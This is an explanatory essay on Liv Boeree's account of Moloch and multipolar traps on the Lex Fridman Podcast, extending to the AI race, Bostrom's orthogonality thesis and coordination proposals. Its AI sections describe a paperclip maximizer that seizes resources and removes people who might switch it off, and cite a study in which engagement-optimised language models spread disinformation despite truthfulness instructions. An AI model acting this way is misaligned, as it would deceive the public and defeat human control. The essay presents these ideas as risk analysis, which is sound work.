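# Liv Boeree on Moloch and the AI race in Lex Fridman Podcast #314

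## What does Boeree mean by Moloch, and how does such a trap work?

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and poker champion who explains game theory to a general audience. She has a degree in physics with astrophysics from the University of Manchester. She won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo in 2010 and a World Series of Poker title in 2017, and announced in 2019 that she was quitting professional poker. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, which advises donors on choosing charities, and since 2015 she has spoken publicly about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Lex Fridman released a long interview with her on 24 August 2022 as episode 314 of the Lex Fridman Podcast.

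Boeree uses the name Moloch for incentives that push competitors to sacrifice something they value to get ahead, and that leave them all worse off once everyone has made the sacrifice. She calls it "the god of unhealthy competition", though she does not believe in a literal demon. She describes it as an emergent phenomenon that arises when many people each respond sensibly to bad incentives, so it doesn't require a villain. The discussion takes up about half an hour of the interview, which lasts 3 hours and 35 minutes on YouTube. It runs from 1:19:38 to 1:48:50 in the podcast's chapter list, and the YouTube times are about five minutes earlier.

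### Game theory in brief

Boeree knew the game theory behind Moloch from playing poker. Game theory is the study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Top poker players now run software between sessions that plays billions of practice hands to find strategies no opponent can exploit. The software searches for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone.

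Boeree's example is rock-paper-scissors, played for all your money against someone you know nothing about. The safe plan is to throw each option a third of the time, at random. Against a player who does that, every option wins, loses and ties equally often, so no change of plan improves your average. If both players play this way, neither can gain by switching, and they are in equilibrium. If one of them starts throwing rock 40% of the time and the other two options 30% each, the opponent can throw only paper and will win about 40 rounds in a hundred while losing about 30. Boeree said that a player who leaves the equilibrium is at a disadvantage, but in this game that becomes true only when the opponent notices and adjusts.

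An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. In rock-paper-scissors the difference hardly matters, because one player's win is the other's loss, so no other result would be better for both. Moloch arises in games where everyone would prefer a different result, but players who each act in their own interest cannot sustain it.

### Where the name comes from

Boeree's story starts around 300 BC with a Canaanite or Carthaginian cult whose members sacrificed their own children to Moloch in exchange for power in war. She added that nobody knows whether the cult existed. The name is biblical. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, lists five mentions in Leviticus, four in Kings and one each in Jeremiah, Amos and Acts. The Carthaginian setting came later, when rabbinical tradition linked the biblical figure to Greek and Roman reports of child sacrifice at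 Carthage.

Boeree then moved straight to 1927 because she thought the name had been little used in between, though Milton had made Moloch one of the great warriors among the rebel angels of *Paradise Lost*, and by the nineteenth century writers were using the word for any cause that demanded excessive sacrifice. Her 1927 example, Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, brings the figure close to her meaning. Its gleaming city depends on an underground machine that keeps killing the workers who run it, and the hero has a vision of the machine as Moloch.

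Allen Ginsberg took the idea from Lang for the second part of his poem "Howl", where the word "Moloch" occurs 39 times. Ginsberg wrote the poem in 1954 and 1955, performed it in San Francisco in October 1955 and published it in 1956, though Boeree dated it to the 1960s.

The blogger Scott Alexander connected Moloch with game theory in *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his site Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. Boeree said it might be her favourite piece of writing of all time. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thought this was correct but too narrow, and read the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. Nobody does, and he found the demon useful because picturing the system as an agent makes it obvious how little it behaves like one.

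Alexander went through fourteen cases. In ten, including arms races, cancer and sweatshops, competition tends to consume everything competitors can trade away. In the other four, including education and corporate subsidies, something limits the competition and the result is chronic waste. In the pattern he drew from them, people compete for one thing, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up another. Rivals copy the move or drop out. In the end everyone ranks roughly where they did before, but without what they gave up. This process is a race to the bottom, and a situation with many competitors that produces it is a multipolar trap.

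### The fish farms

Alexander gives figures for one of the fourteen cases. He imagines a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms, each owned by a different company and each making $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including itself, $1 a month. A filter removes all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. So if *k* farms don't use filters, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

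| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without a filter earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

With every filter running, each farm makes $700. Then an owner whom Alexander calls Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and disconnects it. Steve now makes $999, and everyone else makes $699. His neighbours see this and disconnect theirs. Once 400 filters are disconnected, Steve makes $600, less than when the lake was clean, and the owners still running filters make $300. If they disconnect theirs too, nobody makes anything. Boeree describes Moloch as the god of lose-lose who passes for the god of win-lose.

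Steve's regret changes nothing, because disconnecting a filter benefits its owner no matter how many others pollute. It saves the owner $300 a month and costs that owner $1 in extra pollution, a net gain of $299. (Alexander puts the gain at $300 because he leaves out the owner's own $1 loss; his other figures are right.) The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the one with no filters, and an owner who reconnected a filter alone on the fully polluted lake would go from earning nothing to losing $299 a month. Each disconnection also takes $1 a month from each of the other 999 farms, so the lake as a whole loses $700 a month.

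All of Alexander's owners except one, Mike, sign a pact to filter. Mike then makes $999 while the signatories make $699, and the pact starts to break down. Pacts are a little more workable than they appear in the story. If *m* farms filter and the rest pollute, each member earns *m* − 300 dollars, so any pact with more than 300 members leaves them better off than if everyone polluted. The difficulty is keeping members, since each could still make $299 more by leaving.

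The two-player version of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Boeree called it "technically" a Moloch system. The trap is harder to escape with more players. Suppose the lake held only three farms and full pollution still cost each of them $1,000. Each farm's waste would then cost its own owner $333, more than the price of the filter, so even three selfish owners would keep the water clean. With four farms, the owner's share of the damage would drop to $250 and filtering would no longer pay. More players also make retaliation harder. In a repeated game between two people, one can answer a betrayal by defecting in the next round, but a farm owner who pollutes in return hurts 998 bystanders as much as the culprit.

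### The stadium, the beauty filter and the news

Boeree's own examples follow the same steps, without figures. The simplest is a football stadium. Someone at the front stands up for a better view, the people behind have to stand to see what they saw before, and soon everyone is standing. Anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. Getting everyone seated again takes what Boeree called top-down coordination, such as an announcement that everyone obeys at once. The stadium differs from the lake because a standing spectator blocks only the people behind. The front row gets a slightly better view and may well be happy with the result, so not quite everybody loses.

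"The Beauty Wars", the first video in Boeree's series on Moloch, was about Instagram beauty filters. She had made it about a year before the interview. People who want to become famous Instagram models compete by posting the most flattering pictures they can. Better make-up techniques come along, then software that improves a face at the touch of a button. The first people to use it gain likes, but they lose the advantage once their rivals have it too, and everyone feels obliged to post a face that is not really theirs. Boeree noticed the pull while trying to build up her own account, and that experience is the main evidence she offered in the interview. Evidence matters more here than in the lake example, where the fish farmers all count their losses in dollars. Whether filters leave most users worse off depends on how those users feel about them, and some may enjoy them.

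Her largest example was the competition for attention, the subject of "The Attention Wars", a second video then in production. Advertisers pay for impressions, so social media platforms, influencers and newspapers all chase clicks. Boeree did not accuse the platforms' founders of planning this. They had investors to please and bills to pay, and little slack to work out how their algorithms might affect society. An outlet that doesn't provoke its readers loses them to one that does. Once every outlet provokes, none gains an advantage, and the result is what Boeree described as a breaking information ecosystem, in which the far left and the far right no longer share a reality. She credited Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, with explaining how this reaches people who never use Twitter. In his account, the algorithm promotes the angriest posts, and journalists on the site turn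 some of them into stories that reach millions.

Boeree said that people everywhere share about seven basic emotions, and that anger is the most useful of them for spreading things online because it moves people to act, while frightened or disgusted people tend to turn away. She said that studies support this but named none. The trap can work with any kind of content, angry or not, that wins attention for whoever posts it and harms everybody when it becomes the norm.

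An experiment in an artificial setting gives some support for that broader trade. In an October 2025 paper, whose abstract Language Log reproduces, Batu El and James Zou optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, even when the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful. El and Zou called the result "Moloch's Bargain", after Alexander's essay. It fits Boeree's picture of accuracy giving way to engagement, but it concerns disinformation in machine-written posts and doesn't test her claim about human anger.

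### Is everything viral harmful, and why has Moloch not won?

Fridman later pushed back on the attention example. After the conversation had equated virality with Moloch, he asked whether Moloch is always negative. Boeree said that it is by definition, whereas competition is neutral. Fridman did not accept that everything viral is harmful. He believes that most people want to be good to each other more than they want to be bad, and that it should be possible, though perhaps harder, to build systems that spread things people learn and grow from. Boeree agreed that positive stories sometimes go viral and said somebody should study why, but she objected to the current structure of the platforms, which she said tilts virality towards Moloch.

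That is a reasonable answer, but if Moloch is harmful by definition, calling something Moloch doesn't show that it is harmful. Somebody still has to show that the competitors end up worse off, as one can for the fish farms by subtraction. Boeree has also loosened the definition at times. On the Clearer Thinking podcast in November 2023, she offered "negative sum games" as an equivalent, but a negative-sum game can destroy value overall while making one player richer, and that player has no reason to want the game to stop.

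The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises a broader objection in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He was answering Alexander, but his point applies equally to Boeree. He argues that if competitors had to sacrifice everything they could trade for an advantage, nothing of value would be left by now, yet plenty is. He goes through Alexander's list case by case, pointing out that repeated prisoner's dilemmas often end in cooperation, that most communities get most people to contribute, and that scientists have organised against the bad statistics in their own fields. Boeree's example on Clearer Thinking was the arms race, in which countries spend a growing share of their income on weapons. Mowshowitz observes that most military budgets seem to stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and that the United States was long annoyed with its allies for spending too little.

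His explanation is that pessimists imagine something close to perfect competition, the economist's model in which many sellers offer identical products, new sellers can enter freely, everyone has full information, and prices fall until they only just cover costs. Alexander's lake, with its thousand identical farms, resembles this model, but few real markets do.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* blames a different assumption, that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if people were only 95% selfish. That would not be enough in the lake example. An owner who counted each dollar lost by another farm as five cents would feel about $50 of guilt over disconnecting the filter, but would gain $299. To keep the filter running, the owner would have to count each dollar as roughly 30 cents. Modest kindness can still change the outcome where the temptation is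 small.

Alexander's essay had already partly answered Mowshowitz. It lists four things that hold the traps back: there may be surplus resources, so nobody has to compete to the limit; ruthlessness may be physically inefficient; the thing people compete over may itself be worth having; and people can coordinate. Alexander expected the first three to fail as technology improves, leaving only coordination. Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete and the gloom about the present unjustified, and his examples persuasively show that people often escape such traps. But he makes an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The everyday resistance that has worked so far, he writes, "won't cut it against an AGI". Boeree next applied the idea of Moloch to the race to build AGI, though she qualified this with "potentially".

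## What did Boeree say about AI in the episode?

Boeree made the remark about the AGI race late in the Moloch discussion, when she called Moloch the "generator function" of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. She took the phrase from Daniel Schmachtenberger, who was a guest on episode 191 and is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public dialogue. Fridman paraphrased it as an engine that creates many such risks. Boeree agreed but made an exception for asteroid impacts, which competition doesn't cause. Bioweapons fit, because even a country that only wants to defend itself has a reason to develop dangerous viruses if its rivals might. She put the AGI race in the same group as bioweapons, but with less certainty.

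When Fridman asked Boeree in 2022 which existential threat troubled her most, she named biological risks, especially engineered pathogens, rather than AI. She chose them mainly because she saw a real chance of preventing some avoidable disasters there. The AI segment came later and lasts just under ten minutes, from 2:39:31 to 2:49:22 in the podcast's chapter list. Boeree said she was definitely worried about AGI, but that on some days she woke up excited about the mysteries it might solve.

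### The argument in steps

She gave most of the argument in under two minutes of uninterrupted speech, and added the point about wisdom shortly afterwards. It goes like this:

1. Escaping multipolar traps may take a coordinator that is all-knowing, wise and benevolent. AGI might be that coordinator, and humanity might not survive without one. Boeree called this the strongest argument for the race to build AGI.
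2. Around 2012 the AI company DeepMind had the field to itself, which she thought was fine. Then other companies started up and created a race dynamic, in which each feels pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because a rival may get there first.
3. A company that trades safety for speed gains an advantage, so it is more likely to build AGI first.
4. Nobody can simply stop all the companies. An attempt would stop "the good ones", which are within the West's reach, and leave the others with better chances than before.
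5. A superintelligent system will not necessarily be wise, so the winner's AGI may turn out to be nothing like the coordinator that people hoped for.

AI, the possible cure for multipolar traps, is therefore being developed inside one. Boeree noticed this herself, saying the race had "the same problem". She called it very difficult, with no clean solution.

The early history of the AI race fits her view that such traps can form without a villain. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a 2015 gathering, held after Google had bought DeepMind, of people who were hopeful about AI, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and people who were worried about it, including Elon Musk. Musk later started OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind, with Sam Altman.

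The AI race can also go wrong with fewer offenders than it takes to ruin Alexander's lake. One polluter does little damage to the lake, but one AI company that skips its safety tests might finish first while its rivals remain careful, and everyone would then have to live with the system it built. If the rivals skip their tests too, each company's chance of winning returns to roughly what it was, and the danger is greater whoever wins.

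### AGI as the coordinator

Boeree's coordinator resembles what Alexander called a Gardener, a superintelligence that would rule over everything and promote human values. Alexander hoped for one because a party outside the competition could change the rules for all the competitors at once.

She was vague about what the coordinator would do. It might make everybody stop the harmful behaviour, provide infrastructure, or redesign systems so that they were no longer vulnerable to Moloch. These roles involve very different amounts of power. An AGI that forces countries to disarm is a world government, while one that designs a better way to verify disarmament treaties could leave the decisions to people.

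Earlier in the interview, Boeree explained why the more powerful version worried her. A dictator has a "God's eye view" and can stop Moloch by forcing people to coordinate, but everyone is then at the mercy of someone who may become a psychopath. Spreading power widely avoids tyranny but makes coordination harder. Her AGI avoids this dilemma only because she stipulated that it would be wise and benevolent.

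*Earth a Status Report*, an Overcoming Bias blog post responding to Alexander's essay, gives a reason to doubt that any single coordinator would stay that way. It argues that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that rot or destroy themselves, and that global governance may well be prone to the same rot. The post is about human institutions, and an AGI might not decay as they do, but if it did, no competitor would be left to replace it.

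Even if AGI would make a good coordinator, that is only a reason to build it eventually. Boeree presented it as a reason for the race, but one careful project could produce the same coordinator in fifty years. Racing makes sense only if humanity cannot wait that long.

### How much time is there?

Fridman hoped that AI would develop slowly enough for people to keep debating it and to correct each version as the system became more intelligent. Boeree agreed that buying time was good. She said that "everyone needs to chill out" and that humanity had millennia to work this out. But she added that some people think humanity won't get through the next few decades without an all-wise coordinator. She thought there was an argument for that too, and ended with "I don't know."

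Some invented numbers can help compare the two views. Suppose that finishing AGI today would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, that another year of safety work would cut this to 18%, and that a good AGI would end all the other dangers. Finishing now gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. Waiting a year gives 82%, multiplied by the chance of surviving that year, so waiting is better if the other dangers have less than about a 2.4% chance of killing everyone in the meantime.

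That is a high threshold. Someone who gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving another thirty years, which implies a risk of about 2.3% a year, should still wait, though only just. But this assumes that safety work during the extra year makes AGI safer. If it doesn't, waiting just exposes people to the other dangers for longer. Fridman's hope has the same condition, since slow progress helps only if people use the time to find and fix problems.

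### Stopping only some of the companies

Boeree's objection to slowing down was that the wrong companies would stop. Suppose five companies have equal chances of building AGI first. Three are careful, and an AGI from any of them would have a 10% chance of ending in disaster. For the two careless companies, the chance is 50%. The overall risk is 26%. If Western governments shut down the three careful companies, a careless one is certain to win and the risk rises to 50%.

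Alexander had found the same difficulty with whole societies. He concluded that an authoritarian state that suppressed destructive competition within its borders would probably lose to foreign rivals that did not.

The objection is weaker if the remaining companies mostly copy the methods of the ones that stopped, because they would slow down too and might become more careful in the extra time. In the example, a partial stop would reduce the overall risk if it brought the careless companies' chance of disaster below 26%. Boeree also assumed that the companies within Western reach were the careful ones, but offered no evidence beyond her good opinion of DeepMind.

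She knew some of the people there and thought they were among the smartest on earth and well aware of the problem. Fridman praised a culture where excellent engineers also think about philosophy. Boeree added that the group included plenty of game theorists who weren't naive, which mattered because avoiding an arms race is "ultimately a game theory problem".

Such people might be better than most at designing an agreement that rivals would keep. But understanding a trap isn't enough to escape it. Even if the fish farmers had all understood game theory, each would still have gained by disconnecting their filters. If Boeree was right that speed beats safety, DeepMind's caution would make it less likely to win.

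### Intelligence without wisdom

A careful company that won would still have to give its AGI good goals. Boeree described a common hope that anything superintelligent will also be wise enough to know the right goals, and that these will include keeping humanity alive. She said that the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees, because intelligence and wisdom are "kind of orthogonal", meaning a system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

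In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here is skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

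Bostrom argues that even if moral truths exist, a highly intelligent mind would not necessarily discover what is right and do it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future suffering on every day except Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could be brilliant at arranging his life to suit this preference. A machine could likewise be superb at planning but lack whatever it takes to understand moral truths fully or be moved by them.

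*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* lists several gifted people who did terrible things, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, a committed Nazi, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. A handful of cases can't show how often intelligence and goodness go together, but they do show that intelligence doesn't provide the guarantee of goodness Boeree wanted.

Her version differs from Bostrom's because she described wisdom as knowing what the right goals are, whereas Bostrom's machine could understand exactly what people value and still not care. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains that people mistakenly expect benevolence to come with intelligence because they like to think of intelligent humans that way.

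Boeree then asked how to make sure that intelligence and wisdom go together. Bostrom's thesis allows for this, since it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom thought that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

### The paperclip maximizer

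Fridman mentioned a paperclip maximizer in his first question about AI, but they didn't discuss it properly until about twenty minutes later, in the part of the interview on aliens. He asked whether life on Earth would start again if something wiped it out. Boeree said that this depended on the cause, and that a paperclip maximizer would leave complex life very little chance.

In the thought experiment, a superintelligent AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice towards people, but they are made of useful atoms and might try to switch it off. Bostrom argues that a very wide range of final goals would give such an agent reason to gather resources and remove threats. Limiting the number of paperclips might not help, because an AI that wanted exactly 32 could keep using resources to check that it had made 32. Boeree imagined the maximizer working out how to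 cross space and turning every atom it could reach into paperclips, which would permanently limit what the universe could become.

Boeree called the paperclip maximizer "the ultimate instantiation" of Moloch because it sacrifices everything else to a single simple measure. But the comparison leaves out competition, because a paperclip maximizer that has taken over the world has no competitors and gets exactly the outcome it aims for. Bostrom calls an agent without serious rivals a singleton, and points out that it would have no arms races to worry about. Humanity could therefore escape every multipolar trap and still be destroyed by a paperclip maximizer.

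Boeree's coordinator, at least in its most powerful form, would also be a singleton. Its goal distinguishes it from the paperclip maximizer, so the hope that AGI will defeat Moloch depends on solving the problem of orthogonality first.

Boeree called the paperclip example silly and fun to play with, and said that it didn't have much practical application to AI safety. Fridman suggested that complexity and even life might emerge from the paperclips, as they had from the simple laws of physics. Boeree called this "pathological optimism", though she liked it as a philosophy.

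Fridman then asked whether it would make her sad if beautiful, conscious AI systems replaced humanity. Boeree said it would, although AI risk troubled her less emotionally than biological risk, because an AI that killed everyone might at least go on to do something interesting. The idea saddened her because the killing would be unnecessary. She said a truly wise superintelligence could create abundance and leave people a small part of an enormous universe, without fearing that they might build a rival to it. That is plausible for a wise system, but abundance alone would not protect people from a maximizer, because it could always use more atoms.

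### Is it just another prediction of doom?

Towards the end of the AI segment, Fridman said he was suspicious of claims that humanity might not last a few more decades. People throughout history had predicted imminent doom, and he thought they enjoyed it. He compared the appeal to that of conspiracy theories, which let people feel important for working out something everyone else has missed. He expected life to go on even after a nuclear war.

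Past failed predictions of doom are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of the date. They are weaker evidence that humanity is safe, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

Boeree replied with a different concern, that talk of doom could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Fridman agreed. In AI, for example, a company that hears its rivals are racing has a reason to speed up. Boeree wondered whether their own conversation was doing more good than harm, but decided it was worthwhile because it made people aware of the problem, and Fridman's listeners were curious people who might think about solutions. She also believed the danger had grown since 2010, so people were right to think about it more.

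Boeree thought that faith could help them do so without despair. She said she truly believed that something out there wants humanity to win, but acknowledged that this might only be a useful fiction. Either way, people would have to come up with the solutions themselves, and she thought they would make it with a lot of work.

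## What ways out has Boeree proposed, in the episode and since?

Boeree did not have a finished solution to Moloch when Lex Fridman interviewed her. She had been working on a video series about it for a year and a half and wanted the series to end with one. In the interview, she and Fridman tried out several ideas, mostly for social media, and she has since applied some of them to AI.

### Rules from above and control from below

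A rule imposed by an authority can end a trap because it changes everybody's behaviour at once, so nobody has to go first. On Alexander's lake, an owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting the filter, so a fine of $300 a month would lead even a completely selfish owner to keep it running. But the authority that collects the fine could turn into the dictator Boeree feared.

Fridman ran into the same problem when he proposed fighting propaganda bots with a bot army that spreads love. Boeree warned that well-meant schemes can have unforeseen side effects. Fridman didn't trust himself to run the army either, because he expected to get annoyed with people and use the bots against them. They settled on an army with no leader, but Fridman then asked whether Moloch could arise in a fully decentralised system. Boeree agreed that such systems are very vulnerable to it. She said that where nobody has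 authority, people may be unable to coordinate even in a pandemic.

She saw this tension between centralised and decentralised power as a bigger conflict than the culture wars, and asked where the right balance lay but didn't propose one. She later said, on Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), that the most robust arrangement would ideally have both kinds of coordination.

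### Subscriptions, and values before technology

Boeree's most concrete proposal in the episode was to replace advertising with subscriptions. As she told it, the people who built the internet wanted everything to be free but had bills to pay, so they turned to advertisers. A platform that earns money from each advert it shows profits from keeping people refreshing their feeds. A subscriber pays the same for one visit a month as for 500, so the platform no longer gains by being as addictive as possible. Fridman thought this would only slow the spread of posts, and Boeree replied that slowing it was good.

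Subscriptions would weaken the incentive without removing it, since people cancel services they hardly use. Users would also still compete with each other for likes. And a platform that switched alone would be charging for something its rivals give away. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, raised a similar difficulty about any site that stops maximising the time people spend on it. Boeree accepted this and said one would have to redesign all the platforms, and then the older media they compete with. Greenberg suggested the smaller step of asking perhaps one user in a thousand how they felt about the last few minutes. Boeree hoped people were now unhappy enough with their scrolling to reward a company that asked.

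Boeree also wanted to reverse the order in which society makes its choices. She told Fridman that new technology currently shapes how people form groups, and that those groups determine which ideas spread. She would start by asking which values make people happy and healthy and keep society safe, then work out social structures to support them, and only then build the technology. This is appealing, but a company that waits for society to agree on its values will launch after one that doesn't. The proposal needs a way to hold back companies that won't wait, so it depends on solving the coordination problem first.

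### Win-Win

When Fridman asked what the reverse of Moloch was, Boeree introduced Win-Win, a character she had invented for the end of her series. Win-Win, formally named Omnia, is purple and turquoise, mischievous and wise. It wants the game to keep going, whereas Moloch, who wears red and black, must win the game in front of it. Win-Win mostly cooperates but enjoys some competition, which it contains to keep the side effects under control. Boeree said she didn't know how it would do this, but offered it as an idea worth spreading. She later called it her "hand-wavy solution", saying she lacked the knowledge to devise a mathematically rigorous one.

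On Clearer Thinking, Boeree gave the Olympics as an example of healthy competition, since only a few athletes can win medals but the whole world enjoys the contest. Greenberg pointed out that athletes also take banned drugs. Boeree replied that suspicion alone encourages this. A runner who thinks each of thirty opponents has a 5% chance of cheating should put the chance that at least one of them is cheating at about 79%, and can then more easily justify doing the same. She thought that keeping sport clean took heavy penalties, good information and a governing body. Win-Win therefore describes the result people should want, but reaching it takes the same measures as any other escape from Moloch.

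### Can people escape a trap from within?

Boeree said the spectators in the stadium example can't get back to their seats from within the system. She was less sure when Fridman asked whether people could redesign a game while playing it, and said there was no option but to try.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, collected cases in which people had successfully managed shared resources. Prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma are stuck because they can't talk to each other or change the rules, but people who share a pasture or a fishing ground often can. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families owned their fields privately and shared the summer mountain pastures. Any family would gain by sending up another cow, but too many cows would ruin the grass. In 1483 the villagers signed articles forming an association to manage the shared land. A rule from 1517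 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain than they could feed through the winter. A local official enforced it and kept half the fines. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture.

The rule worked without anyone having to calculate how much grass the mountain could spare. It tied each family's share to the hay the family could grow, and neighbours could check compliance by counting cows. Ostrom compared lasting arrangements like this one with failed ones and found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet, but AI developers meet few of them.

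| Ostrom's condition | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what people share and who may use it | Partly: few companies lead, but others can join the race |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | No: each company mostly writes its own safety policy |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | No: companies can revise their own policies, but the public has little say |
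| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Barely: outsiders test some models, but rivals can't watch each other's training |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No: companies have no agreed way to penalise each other |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | No: they have no shared body for this |
| Government lets users organise themselves | Partly: voluntary policies are legal, but competition law may forbid some agreements between rivals |
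| In large systems, local bodies that fit into larger ones | Hardly: no such structure covers the whole race |

A handful of AI companies can negotiate more easily than a whole village of herders. But the herders could learn from their mistakes. An extra cow spoils a little grass, and the village can fine its owner before the next summer. If one company builds an uncontrollable AGI, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Ostrom's cases disprove the general claim that people caught in a trap can't undo it themselves, but they don't show that AI companies can.

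Two ideas from Clearer Thinking could supply some of what is missing. Boeree was excited about zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related techniques in nuclear disarmament, so inspectors could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. If a company could prove in the same way that it had run an agreed safety test, its rivals could monitor it without seeing its secrets. Nobody in the conversation suggested that such a proof existed for AI.

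Greenberg's other idea came from Kickstarter, the website where backers pay for a project only if enough others do. Suppose the fish farmers signed a binding pact that took effect only once all 1,000 had joined. Mike, the owner who stayed out of Alexander's pact, would no longer earn $999 by refusing. His refusal would keep the pact from taking effect, the lake would fill with waste and he would earn nothing, whereas signing would bring him $700. But someone would still have to enforce the pact, and it would have to include everyone who could pollute the lake. A similar pact among AI companies would not include a company founded the following year.

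### From the media to AI

Boeree seems to have released the video she was making as "The Attention Wars" under the title "Moloch: The Media Wars", which appears next to "The Beauty Wars" in the description of her later video *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*. The notes to her interview on the podcast Wild link to "Is the Media Moloch Driving Us Mad?", which may be the same video, since the beauty video also has a different name there. The notes also mention a Substack newsletter, but Boeree has made her case about Moloch mainly in videos, talks and interviews.

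In March 2023 Boeree discussed AI at length with Daniel Schmachtenberger, from whom she had taken the phrase "generator function". They spent almost an hour of *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* on capitalism and misaligned incentives before turning to how Moloch drives AI development. Misalignment here means a gap between what a system rewards and what is good for people, whether the system is a machine or an economy.

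The conversation added a danger that doesn't depend on AGI. According to the summary in *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, AI differs from other inventions because it can improve all of them, and anyone with the means will use it for whatever they have an incentive to do. A company that profits from burning fuel or cutting down forests can use AI to do it more efficiently. In the 2022 interview, the AGI race was one trap among several. On this view, AI also speeds up the others, so even a perfectly obedient AI would do harm in a world with bad incentives.

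Boeree repeated the broader comparison that May in *Tristan Harris and Liv Boeree Talk Game Theory*, where she and Harris grouped the race to AGI with climate change, political polarization and nuclear proliferation.

### The TED talk

Boeree brought these themes together for a general audience in *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, a talk she gave at a TED conference on AI in October 2023. TED released the video on 9 November. She began with competition that helps everyone, such as car companies competing to build safer cars and manufacturers competing to make more efficient solar panels. She contrasted this with the competition behind beauty filters, clickbait, plastic pollution and deforestation. She didn't blame capitalism alone, because she thought the problem lay deeper, in game theory.

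She went on to say that AI companies are competing for computing power, funding and talent. She retold her argument about speed and safety from the point of view of a chief executive who believes their team could build powerful AI safely but fears a less careful team will do it first. Investors who want quick returns add to the pressure, even at companies founded with benevolent missions.

She also quoted a chief executive who wanted people to know that his company had made a competitor dance. She didn't name him, but he was Microsoft's Satya Nadella, talking about Google, according to the transcript of her interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol on the podcast Ground Truths. Boeree told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning to go for her opponents' throats at poker. She thought this attitude was fine in a game with clear boundaries,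 where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders come to little harm, but AI development has none of these protections.

As evidence that people can escape, Boeree pointed to the rescue of the ozone layer and the reduction in nuclear weapons. She gave details on Clearer Thinking, a week before TED released the talk. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments banned the cheap, effective chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. By her figures, the number of nuclear weapons fell from about 60,000 to about 13,000 in thirty years. She also cited the Antarctic Treaty, which has reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes since 1959.

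These agreements required less of their members than a pause in the AI race would, since an AI company that slows down might lose the whole prize. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a selfish reason to join. The United States and Russia could scrap most of their warheads and still deter an attack. Antarctica was too cold for anyone to make much money there soon.

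The treaties were also agreements between governments, as Boeree said, but in the talk she drew a different lesson from them. She said smart regulation might help, but the players had the most influence. She asked AI leaders to admit the risks of their technology and to put the common good ahead of their own success. She said that as their machines became more powerful, they would need godlike wisdom to use them well.

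She suggested that the companies could turn the contest into a race to the top by competing to have the strictest security criteria or the greatest commitment to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Topol recalled that she gave some credit to OpenAI, for promising 20% of its resources to alignment, and to Anthropic and DeepMind, but said these were still only words.

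Boeree welcomed Anthropic's scaling policy, among other steps. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense*, the policy barred the company from training models above a certain level unless suitable safety measures were already in place, but Anthropic later loosened it. Such a policy turns a general promise into a condition that outsiders can discuss and rivals can copy. It is also easy to adopt, because it barely constrains the company until a model approaches the limit, when stopping may mean giving up a lead.

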